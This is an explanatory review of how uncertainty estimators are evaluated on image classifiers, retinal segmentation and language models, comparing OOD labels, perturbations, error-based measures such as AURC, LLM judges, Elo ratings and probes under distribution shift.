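*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The methods included deep ensembles, dropout, evidential networks, several approximate Bayesian methods and the Mahalanobis detector. The ImageNet comparison left out one method because it was unstable. All the others started from the same kind of pretrained network, so differences in architecture can't explain the ImageNet results.

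For methods that produce a distribution over predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues considered up to 14 ways of turning it into a single score and used the best one, so a weak result is unlikely to come from a bad choice of score.

Their OOD inputs were ImageNet photographs with the corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 2. The OOD label therefore marks a perturbation here, and the results provide little evidence about new classes. On ImageNet, the main results were:

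| Task | What the score should track | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Whether the image is corrupted | Mahalanobis best; DDU worst, with an AUROC of 0.675 |
| Error detection | Whether the answer is wrong | Most methods within 0.014 of the ordinary network; two evidential methods clearly better; Mahalanobis fails |
| Abstention | Accuracy on the answers that remain when the most uncertain ones are withheld | All methods above 0.91 except Mahalanobis; the evidential methods lose their lead |
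| Ambiguity | Disagreement between human annotators | Almost all rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46; Mahalanobis uncorrelated |

DDU, the feature-based method of Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, came last, so using internal features isn't enough to do well at OOD detection. The Mahalanobis detector also uses them, but it had an advantage because Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it to recognise these same corruptions at severity 2. Ensembles overtook it at severity 3, and it did worse than the ordinary network at severities 4 and 5.

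They also correlated the methods' results on different pairs of tasks. Most tasks favoured the same methods to some extent, but OOD detection was the exception on ImageNet and also differed from the other tasks on CIFAR-10. These correlations cover only scores between 0 and 1, such as the top probability of the averaged prediction, because measuring calibration requires them. They therefore don't show how much the results would differ between tasks if the scores were measures of disagreement.

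The formula for a perfect error marker helps explain why OOD detection is the exception. The ordinary network's accuracy was 78.5% on clean images, and severity 2 lowered it by 27%. A marker that flagged every error and nothing else would have an AUROC for OOD detection of about 0.61 if the 27% is a relative fall, or 0.64 if it is in percentage points. Every method, even DDU, scored higher than that, so a better result on this test needn't mean that a method is better at finding errors.

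The ranking of estimators also depends on the dataset. The rank correlation between the methods' results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.52 for error detection, 0.37 for OOD detection, and at most 0.5 on nine of the 13 tasks. If two papers use different signals and different datasets, their disagreement about the best estimator may therefore be due to the datasets rather than the signals.

### Error detection as images get worse

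Mucsányi and colleagues found that most estimators detect errors about as well on perturbed ImageNet images as on clean ones. For dropout, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest of the five severities, but the AUROC for error detection stayed almost constant across all of them. They report that every other method behaved similarly except the Mahalanobis detector, which was poor at error detection throughout.

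Even if the AUROC stays the same, a user who accepts every unflagged answer can be much worse off when the classifier becomes less accurate. Suppose a warning flag catches 80% of the wrong answers and also marks 20% of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80. If the classifier's accuracy is 78.5%, about 6% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If its accuracy is 25%, about 43% are wrong.

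The result also didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, where error detection got worse along with accuracy, although the drop in accuracy was very similar on both datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimates degrade less on ImageNet because its training set covers such a wide range of natural images.

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, also found that error detection got worse, this time on photographs of the retina. The network marks which pixels belong to blood vessels, and the estimator gives each pixel an uncertainty score. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true vessels, from 0 to 1. The mild damage was slight noise and blur, and the strong damage was heavier noise, wider blur and a fourfold reduction in resolution:

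| Damage | Dice | AUROC for error detection | Fall in error rate after withholding each image's most uncertain pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti emphasises that strong damage lowered Dice by 75% but AUROC by only 14%. However, AUROC's margin above chance fell by 42%, from 0.265 to 0.155, and all of that drop had occurred by the mild damage level. Withholding uncertain pixels also became much less useful at that level.

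The contrast with ImageNet may be partly due to the amount of training data. Maganti trained on 16 retinal photographs, although part of the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. The choice of score may also matter, because the retinal figures appear to come from dropout with mutual information, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues could choose from many scores. The kinds of error may also differ. Maganti warns about thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background, and blur could make such errors more common by hiding vessels.

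The falls in performance aren't directly comparable either, because an ImageNet accuracy below 25% means that most predictions are wrong, while a low Dice can occur when most are right. Suppose vessels cover a tenth of an image. A network that finds a tenth of the vessel pixels and marks nothing else has a Dice of 0.18 and gets 9% of the pixels wrong. A network that marks every pixel as a vessel has the same Dice but gets 90% wrong.

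The retinal evidence is also weak. The test set had only 20 images, and the AUROC for dropout with 30 runs on undamaged images is 0.722 in one of the paper's tables and 0.838 in another. That gap is slightly larger than the fall from 0.765 to 0.655. When Maganti tested the network on two other collections of retinal photographs, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.727, but the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other. A real change of image source may therefore harm error detection less than artificial noise and blur do, even when the network's predictions get worse.

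### Failure detection across shifts

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, raise the same objection to OOD detection as Guérin and colleagues. They argue that if a method is meant to catch a classifier's failures, researchers should test it on those failures and not on an OOD label. They make an exception for anomaly detection where there is no classification task, and so no classifier errors to catch.

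They also object to comparing methods by their AUROC for error detection, because some methods change the classifier and therefore the errors to be detected. A method that made the classifier worse could get a higher AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among accepted answers as the acceptance threshold varies.

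For example, suppose a classifier gives four answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates among the one, two, three and four most confident answers are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, so the AURC is about 6%. If the wrong answer has the second-highest confidence, the rates are 0%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the AURC is about 27%. A lower AURC is better, and both fewer errors and a better ranking reduce it.

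AUROC and AURC favoured different estimators in one comparison on the CIFAR sets. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability assigned to the true class, had a higher AUROC than the average top probability from dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the lower (better) AURC, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several fields on six training sets, including wildlife photographs and medical images of tissue. They used small convolutional networks and a pretrained vision transformer. The tests included ordinary images, corruptions, unfamiliar varieties of known classes (such as a breed of ape missing from the training data) and new classes. For the new-class tests, they removed the ordinary images the classifier got wrong. The only errors left were on images from new classes,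 all of which the classifier got wrong, so the OOD label and the error label were identical.

With the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the AURCs in percent were:

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
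| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis detector is better on two of the three sets of new classes but worse on every test with known classes. Someone who chose it for its results on new classes would accept, on average over the thresholds, more errors on ordinary images and more than twice as many on unfamiliar varieties of known classes.

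Another OOD score, the largest raw output, shows how such a trade-off can arise. Its supporters argue that the overall size of the raw outputs can help reveal unfamiliar inputs, and that converting them into probabilities discards it. But the size isn't a good guide to whether the answer is right. With two classes, raw outputs of 10 and 9.9 give the top class a probability of only 0.52, while outputs of 5 and 0 give it 0.99, yet the largest raw output ranks the first answer as more certain. In the CIFAR-100 tests, this score improved the AURC on new classes from CIFAR-10 from 23.8% to 22.6%, but worsened it on ordinary images from 1.4% to 2.4%.

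Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. On tests without new classes, the maximum softmax probability was best or close to best, either from one run or averaged over 50 runs with dropout. But the better of these two versions varied between tests, so choosing one in advance could give much worse results. With the vision transformer on shifted tissue images, a single run was better, with an AURC of 6.3% compared with 30.4% for dropout. On new classes in the wildlife photographs, dropout was better, at 16.3% compared with 26.7%. The study didn't include deep ensembles.

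They found that rounding may have led earlier studies to underrate the softmax score. Computers often store probabilities as 32-bit numbers and round values very close to 1 to exactly 1, which loses the order among those predictions. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of predictions and lowered the AUROC for error detection from 0.95 to 0.86. Storing the raw outputs with higher precision before converting them to probabilities avoids most of the problem.

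### Matching the measure to the task

A researcher can also keep the same ensemble and change only the formula that turns its predictions into a score. Kotelevskii and Panov did this with estimates of total risk, Bayes risk (the unavoidable part) and excess risk (the rest). Each loss function gives a different set of measures. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the loss is the Brier score, the estimated total risk is 0.50, with a Bayes risk of 0.18 and an excess risk of 0.32. Under zero-one loss, members that agree on the top class have no estimated excess risk, however much their probabilities differ.

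They trained ensembles of 20 networks on the CIFAR sets and on versions in which they had shuffled some of the labels. The table gives the AUROC for a selection of their tests, averaged over several losses and ways of estimating each risk:

| Training data | What the score should detect | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
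| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wrong answers | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 with shuffled labels | Wrong answers | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Excess risk was best at detecting blurred copies of familiar images and usually worst at detecting wrong answers, roughly as one would expect of a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But it was worse than Bayes risk at detecting new classes, the most common test of epistemic uncertainty. Kotelevskii and Panov suggest that the ensemble's predictions are a poor substitute for the true label probabilities when none of the known labels fits. They recommend total risk as a safe choice when the kind of input is unknown.

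The columns for Bayes and total risk are similar partly because each risk is calculated as the average of two estimates, one of which is the same for both. For log loss, for example, the shared estimate is the predictive entropy, which also reflects disagreement between the members. The table is therefore better evidence about the weakness of excess risk than about how the other two compare.

The same framework gives a reason why the softmax score works well. Under zero-one loss, the estimated Bayes risk is 1 minus the top probability. If the probabilities are correct, this is the chance that the top answer is wrong, and no other score based on the input could rank errors better on average. Overconfident probabilities can do as well if they put the answers in the same order as the correct ones would.

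The match between the training loss and the uncertainty measure can also matter. Kotelevskii and Panov got consistently good results when they used the same loss to train the networks and derive the measure, while mismatched pairs sometimes did poorly. A later version of this work, *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025), concludes more generally that measures derived in this way are useful for detecting both OOD inputs and errors.

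*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger et al., 2025) classifies measures partly by which model makes the prediction. That model can be one network or the average of several, and the two can have different risks for the same input. In the paper's experiments, choosing a measure that fits the predicting model was important on in-distribution data. The paper also reports limitations of epistemic measures on OOD data, in line with the results for new classes above.

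Other evidence suggests that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are a poor guide to choosing a measure. Mucsányi and colleagues split the predictive entropy of 12 methods into average entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic). On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. Jaeger and colleagues found that average entropy generally did better than mutual information on ordinary images, but that mutual information did not generally do better under shift.

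### Separate results or a single standard

Mucsányi and colleagues interpret the disagreement as evidence that no general uncertainty exists for an estimator to capture. On this view, researchers should report each signal separately and design estimators for particular tasks. Jaeger and colleagues would instead use the classifier's actual errors to judge any method meant to catch failures, applying one measure across a wide variety of shifts.

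A single standard makes it harder to present a method only on the test that suits it. It also penalises methods that improve OOD detection but accept more wrong answers. But researchers can measure errors in several ways, and these also give different results. The evidential methods ranked errors best on ImageNet, but lost their advantage once the measure accounted for their lower accuracy.

Even with a single measure, which estimator is better depends on the conditions a user expects. Suppose the CIFAR-100 classifier above is used in ordinary conditions part of the time and in conditions like the TinyImageNet test the rest of the time. If we weight the AURCs by time, the Mahalanobis detector is better than the softmax score only if the TinyImageNet-like conditions make up more than about 18% of the time. A benchmark that weights the two conditions equally would favour the Mahalanobis detector,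 although many users would do better with the softmax score.

Separate reporting suggests choosing different estimators for different jobs. A hospital could use the Mahalanobis detector to flag unfamiliar scans and the softmax score to decide which predictions to accept on the remaining scans. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis detector and an ordinary network's uncertainty on ImageNet, so the two scores provide largely different information. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each score wrongly flags 5% of good predictions, together they could flag up to 10%.

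If the hospital judges estimators by how well they detect errors, it should collect a labelled sample of the scans it expects, including some from other scanners, and compare AURCs. The softmax score is a sensible starting point, and a more complex method has to reduce the number of accepted errors to be worth using. But if the sample contains no scans of the wrong body part, the hospital can't tell from this comparison which method would catch them.

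Using errors as the standard is most justified when the score decides whether to accept an answer, because OOD results can favour a method that is worse at making that decision. If the aim is to find new classes, the OOD label is the outcome of interest and is worth reporting separately. When nobody can label data from the new source, an OOD test may be the only one available, but it is a poor predictor of which method will find the most errors because results on the two tasks agree only weakly.

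## What happens when the tests are applied to language models?

Judging an uncertainty estimator by a model's errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. With an image classifier, that means comparing the predicted class with the label. But a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so researchers usually rely on a program to grade answers. These programs make mistakes and often disagree with each other. Ielanskyi and colleagues proposed using OOD labels and perturbation strength for generated text because neither depends on the model's answer.

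One paper is mainly about confabulations, which are generated answers with no support in the prompt or the training data. It lists the tests used in 14 earlier papers on uncertainty in generated text. Eleven of those papers used question answering, and only two had people judge the outputs.

### Scores for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation*, turned this into a score called G-NLL. The model picks the most probable token at each step, and the score is the negative logarithm of the resulting answer's probability:

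$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

Every token adds to the sum, so long answers tend to get high scores even when the model is fairly sure of each token. *Uncertainty-LINE* (2025) describes this as a cause of unreliable estimates. Length normalisation divides the sum by $T$, and perplexity is the exponential of the result. G-NLL and perplexity can put the same two answers in opposite orders:

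| Answer | G-NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, each with probability 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Other scores need several sampled answers. Predictive entropy for text is the average negative log-probability of the samples, so it can be high because the wording varies, even when the meaning doesn't. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Suppose a model answers "Shakespeare", "William Shakespeare", "It was Shakespeare" and "Marlowe" with a probability of 0.25 each. The predictive entropy is 1.39 nats. The first three answers mean the same thing, so semantic entropy adds their probabilities. The two groups then have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the semantic entropy is 0.56 nats.

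The simplest score is the length of the answer, on the theory that longer answers indicate more uncertainty. Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested the probability of the least likely token and P(True), the model's rating of its own answer. They also tested EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal representations of several answers differ, and TokenSAR, which gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning.

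### Judges that disagree

Automatic grading usually compares a model's answer with a reference answer. ROUGE and BLEU, two older families of measures, count the words or sequences of words that the two answers share. Researchers choose a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. In a newer method, they give another language model the question and both answers and ask it whether the first model's answer is correct, yes or no.

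Word-overlap measures can count a correct answer as wrong when it is short. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard implementation of ROUGE-2 returns zero if either the reference or the model's answer has fewer than two words, and that BLEU's does the same below four words. Most reference answers in the question-answering datasets have only one or two words. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris", both measures count the answer as wrong.

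When a language model judges answers, its verdict can depend on the model and the instructions, and it can change between runs because the judge samples its reply. Under one set of instructions, the judge checked whether the proposed answer meant the same as the reference, and under another, whether it was correct. The choice of instructions mattered most on COLLIE, a dataset of tasks that require writing text under certain constraints, because a text can meet all the constraints and still have nothing in common with the reference.

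A researcher who can choose among these judges can make a method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each score was among the best three in their question-answering tests. They did this first with an average over several language-model judges, then with the judge that most favoured the score:

| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
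| Least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

With the averaged judges, length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three most often. A supporter of G-NLL could raise its top-three frequency from 0.375 to 0.688, higher than any figure for semantic entropy, without changing the score or the model's answers. Even answer length, which ignores content, could rank in the top three in more than half of the tests.

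Averaging over judges reduces the random error in measured AUROC. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved that standard deviation, and more than ten brought little further benefit. Judging all the experiments cost about $40, so expense is a poor reason to use only one judge.

But averaging doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong, because every judge uses the same reference. The researchers looked at the 15 TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement among judges and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "wild cat".

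Summaries are harder still to judge, because an accurate summary can be incomplete or badly written. In *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, He, Yang and colleagues built a summarisation benchmark with 31 quality measures in four groups, because they were concerned that results depend on measures that may conflict.

Some tasks do not need a judge because a program can run tests on generated code or check whether a text meets its constraints. Ielanskyi and colleagues used both kinds. Errors on these tasks are reliable risk indicators, but they provide little evidence about questions of fact. OOD labels and perturbations can cover such questions, provided they are related to risk.

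### Questions without answers

Researchers had applied OOD tests to generated text before. Malinin and Gales (2020) gave translation systems sentences with shuffled words and sentences in the wrong language. Ren and colleagues (2023) developed an OOD detector for summarisation and translation and also used it to decide which outputs to withhold. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), whom Ielanskyi and colleagues cite, compared density-based detectors with deep ensembles on translation, summarisation and question answering.

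An OOD label is easier to define for a system with a narrow task. If a system is trained only to translate English into German, a French sentence is clearly OOD. A general language model is trained on a large share of the public web, and its developers rarely publish a full list of sources, so it is hard to name a kind of text that is missing from its training data.

Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore used questions without a known or available answer. They found only two suitable datasets, though they say there may be others and that OOD detection wasn't their main focus. Known-Unknowns contains questions with no settled answer. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages, and 5,945 of the questions in their tests have no answer in the passage. A good uncertainty score should be higher for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones.

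The unanswerable SQuAD questions come from the same dataset as the answerable ones and concern similar passages, so they aren't unfamiliar to the models in the way that house numbers are to an animal classifier. The dataset has also been public since 2018, so the models may have trained on both kinds of question. The label marks whether the passage contains the answer. This is closer to semantic shift than to a change of source, because no answer taken from the passage is right when the question is unanswerable.

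However, a language model has an option that an image classifier usually lacks. It can reply that the passage doesn't say. If it does this reliably, its risk on unanswerable questions is low, and a correct uncertainty score should be low too. The formula for a perfect error marker shows how much this matters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model answered 94% of the answerable SQuAD questions correctly. The table shows what the marker's AUROC against the OOD label would be if the model correctly declined different shares of the unanswerable ones:

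| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Error rate on them | AUROC of the error marker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.97 |
| Half | 50% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.495 |

The label is a good indicator of risk if a model always makes up an answer to unanswerable questions, but it is useless if the model nearly always declines. Ielanskyi and colleagues didn't record whether responses to these questions were correct, so their results don't show how often their models made up an answer rather than declining.

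Known-Unknowns has a different problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe its questions as unanswerable in one place and as having controversial answers in another, which imply different kinds of uncertainty. A model that has read many arguments on both sides of a controversy may vary its answers because the question is open, not because it lacks information. That is aleatoric uncertainty, whereas researchers usually expect OOD inputs to raise epistemic uncertainty. A model could also consistently reply that experts disagree, which would be correct and give low semantic entropy.

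This mismatch may make the test fairer to the scores, because most of them use a single model with fixed weights and, as Ielanskyi and colleagues note, estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Such scores should rise on an ambiguous question, but not necessarily on unfamiliar text. A good result would then show that a score detects ambiguity, which is useful but isn't what the test's name suggests.

Ielanskyi and colleagues were more cautious with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They ran the models on it at reviewers' request but left the results out of their overall ratings because it was unclear what kind of uncertainty its correctness labels reflect. The same doubt applies to controversial questions.

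The best argument for the SQuAD label is that it closely matches confabulation. If the model gives a definite answer to an unanswerable question, the passage can't support that answer, so no judge has to compare it with a reference. Someone would still need to separate definite answers from refusals, but that is easier than judging whether an answer is correct.

Changes in what users ask would provide another kind of OOD label. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum) introduces a framework for measuring these changes, which occur as a deployed model gets new users and tasks. A label that separates earlier prompts from later ones would describe a shift that occurs in deployment. But many later prompts would be no harder than earlier ones, so evaluators would also need to compare error rates on the two groups.

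### Moving the words of a passage

Ielanskyi and colleagues ran the perturbation test on SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short passages. They did not change the question, but moved randomly chosen words to other positions in the passage. They measured perturbation strength as the share of words moved.

They report each model's accuracy on the original datasets, such as 86% on CoQA for the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, but not on the shuffled passages. Their results therefore don't test the assumption that shuffling raises the risk.

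Whether shuffling a passage's words hides the answer depends on the question. If the passage is "The ferry left Oslo at noon with forty passengers", the answer to "How many passengers were there?" survives any shuffling. But shuffling "Ana beat Ben after Ben had beaten Carl" can make it impossible to tell who beat whom. Most reference answers are only one or two words long, so the answer itself often survives, but the model loses the evidence that connects it to the question. A model that can restore the original order loses less of that evidence.

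A model may also be able to answer a question without the passage. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which most language models were trained on, so a question about a famous battle may be easy however badly the passage is scrambled. That training wouldn't help with a question about a made-up story. An experimenter could test for this by asking the questions without the passages and excluding those the model still answers correctly.

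Low strengths often leave the important part of the passage untouched. If the answer depends on one sentence of ten words and the experimenter moves a random 10% of the words in a long passage, there is about a 35% chance that none of those ten words moves. At 20%, the chance is about 11%. If the experimenter also draws a new set of words at each strength, then in about 7% of cases the sentence will be damaged in the weaker copy but intact in the stronger one, and a correct uncertainty score should fall as the nominal strength rises. Moving the same words at every higher strength, plus some new ones, would prevent these reversals.

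Shuffling is also only one kind of damage. Users make spelling mistakes, paste incomplete documents and include irrelevant text, but they rarely scramble word order. Ielanskyi and colleagues call for more work on whether their results depend on the type and strength of the perturbation. On images, some methods responded to noise and blur in opposite directions, which is a reason to expect that the results do depend on these factors.

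### How the Elo ratings work

The experiments covered models from the Llama-3, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 and Falcon Mamba families. Falcon Mamba, unlike the others, has no attention mechanism. Some models were trained only on general text, and others were also trained to follow instructions. With so many models, datasets and scores, a reader could find results to support almost any ranking. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore combined the results using Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

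Every uncertainty score starts with a rating of 1,000. At each step, the procedure picks a random combination of dataset and model, and two random scores. The one with the higher AUROC on that combination wins, and both ratings change. For score A playing against score B, the standard Elo update is

$$R_A\leftarrow R_A+K\,(S_A-E_A),\qquad E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply. Ielanskyi and colleagues set $K$ to 2. If both scores have a rating of 1,000, the winner moves to 1,001 and the loser to 999. If A has 1,200 and B has 1,000, A's expected chance is 0.76, so A gains 0.48 points for a win but loses 1.52 for a defeat. After 100,000 steps they averaged the ratings over the last 1,000. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that a score will do better on a randomly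 chosen combination.

Unlike an average rank, the rating method can compare scores tested on sets of tasks that only partly overlap. It can also give separate ratings for each task, each type of model, and the OOD and perturbation tests. The comparison includes a random score, and if its rating is high, the real scores are doing little better than chance.

The ratings don't reflect the size of each win. Beating a rival by 0.801 to 0.800 counts as much as beating it by 0.90 to 0.60, although the first difference could easily come from the choice of judge. The ratings also depend on the mix of experiments. The accuracy table of Ielanskyi and colleagues lists nine combinations of dataset and model for constrained text, twelve for question answering and five for code, so a method that suits code has fewer chances to gain points in an overall rating.

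The OOD and perturbation ratings each use only two datasets, and the 100,000 steps draw repeatedly from the same outcomes. This repetition stabilizes the ratings but adds no evidence about how a score would do on a third dataset.

### What the ratings showed

Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude from the ratings that no score is best for every task. Simple scores were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. G-NLL and EigenScore did well on code, where the outputs are longer, and P(True) did not stand out on any task. Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning usually made results worse. Three of the four researchers had also proposed G-NLL, but the table of favourable judges counts against it as much as against most other scores.

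All the scores did poorly on models without instruction training, where the random score had a high rating. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend evaluating these models separately from instruction-tuned ones. Perplexity was above average on instruction-tuned models, though it wasn't the best choice for any particular task.

The perturbation test gave noticeably different results from all the others. Length normalisation improved perplexity and semantic entropy on this test, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found it harmful almost everywhere else. Their question-answering results partly contradict this, because semantic entropy was in the top three in 56% of tests with normalisation and only 13% without it. Both findings could be true if normalised semantic entropy did badly in the remaining tests, but the harm is less general than Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest.

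Answer length also performed very well as an uncertainty score on the perturbation test. The paper leaves the cause of both results to future work. The two results are odd together because G-NLL is the answer length multiplied by the average negative log-probability per token. For a given question, shuffling the passage can lower G-NLL only if it lowers the length or the average. For example, an answer might grow from two tokens to six while the average drops from 0.9 to 0.2, perhaps because the model adds a predictable phrase such as "according to the passage", and G-NLL would fall from 1.8 to 1.2. Comparing the answers before and after shuffling would show how often this happens.

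Answer length could also have done well partly because of how ties were treated. Many answers have only one or two words, so their length often stays the same at every perturbation strength. If the experimenter leaves out inputs with a constant score, answer length is evaluated only on the passages where it changed, while a score like G-NLL, which almost always changes a little, is evaluated on nearly every passage. The paper doesn't describe how it treated ties.

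Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the methods that did best at detecting corrupted photographs also differed from those that did best on the tests based on errors. An overall rating that includes the perturbation test hides this difference.

The OOD and perturbation tests appear to be a later addition to the work. Ielanskyi and colleagues presented an earlier version at a 2025 workshop, and its abstract proposes averaged judges, structured tasks and Elo ratings. The later experiments extend the two tests to generated text but are too small to establish which uncertainty score is best on either.

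### Probes under increasing shift

Researchers can also test a score under a shift, using errors as the risk indicator. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, used this design to study probes. A probe is a small model that reads a language model's internal activity and learns from labelled answers to predict whether a new answer is reliable. They trained more than 2,000 probes and released their test sets as a software library called ProbeDrift.

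They kept the test questions the same and changed the data that the probe had trained on, in five settings:

1. Training data from the same dataset as the test.
2. A mixture of other datasets, some with the same task and some with a different one.
3. One other dataset with the same task.
4. Several datasets with a different task.
5. One dataset with a different task.

The tasks were question answering and summarisation, and every probe had 1,800 training examples. "Out of distribution" here means unlike the probe's training data, regardless of what the language model was trained on. This avoids the difficulty of finding text unlike the training data of a model trained on the web.

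The measure was the prediction-rejection ratio. The experimenter withholds the most uncertain answers first and tracks the average quality of the rest. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, then

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

where the oracle withholds the worst answers first. A perfect score gets 1, a random one gets 0, and a score that tends to withhold good answers gets less than 0.

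The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets with short answers. SAPLMA is a small network that reads the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Uhead is a more complex probe that reads the attention between tokens, and HUQ-SATMD combines a distance-based probe with the probability of the answer. The last row uses only that probability and needs no training, so its result is the same in all five settings:

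| Method | Same dataset | Mixture | One dataset, same task | Several, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

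On familiar data, SAPLMA with the middle layer and Uhead look equally good. When the training data come from one different task, SAPLMA drops to 0.32 and Uhead drops to −0.36, much worse than chance. These drops would not have shown up in a test on familiar data alone. Testing only on the mixture would have favoured HUQ-SATMD, the only probe-based method to beat the answer probability under any shift on short answers, though its lead on the mixture was only 0.02.

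The answer probability is nearly the same quantity as G-NLL, so the result fits the good performance of simple scores in the Elo ratings. But on datasets with long answers, the answer probability did no better than chance, with a ratio of −0.01. With long answers, SAPLMA reached 0.32 on familiar data and at most 0.12 under shift. No score in the comparison worked well for long answers from an unfamiliar dataset.

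Probe performance doesn't fall steadily from one setting to the next. SAPLMA did better when trained on several datasets with a different task than when trained on one dataset with the same task, so the variety of the training data may matter as much as its similarity to the test data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their levels of shift mix factors such as variety, answer length and difficulty. Like the severities of image corruptions, the levels put the settings in order but don't measure distance.

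Despite these failures, simple probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the hidden states do contain information about errors on new data. The pattern that goes with a correct answer seems to change between datasets, so a rule that a probe learned on one doesn't apply to another.

Because the indicator is the quality of the answer, unreliable judges are a problem here too. The main results use AlignScore, a model that estimates how well an answer agrees with the reference. Under the largest shift, SAPLMA kept 51% of its original result on short answers when AlignScore was the judge, but 66% when a language model was. On long answers, the two judges evidently use different criteria, and the choice between them could reverse a conclusion. In a smaller test, a probe trained with AlignScore had a ratio of 0.39 on familiar data. When the researchers trained it on a language model's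 verdicts and still evaluated it with AlignScore, the ratio was −0.08.

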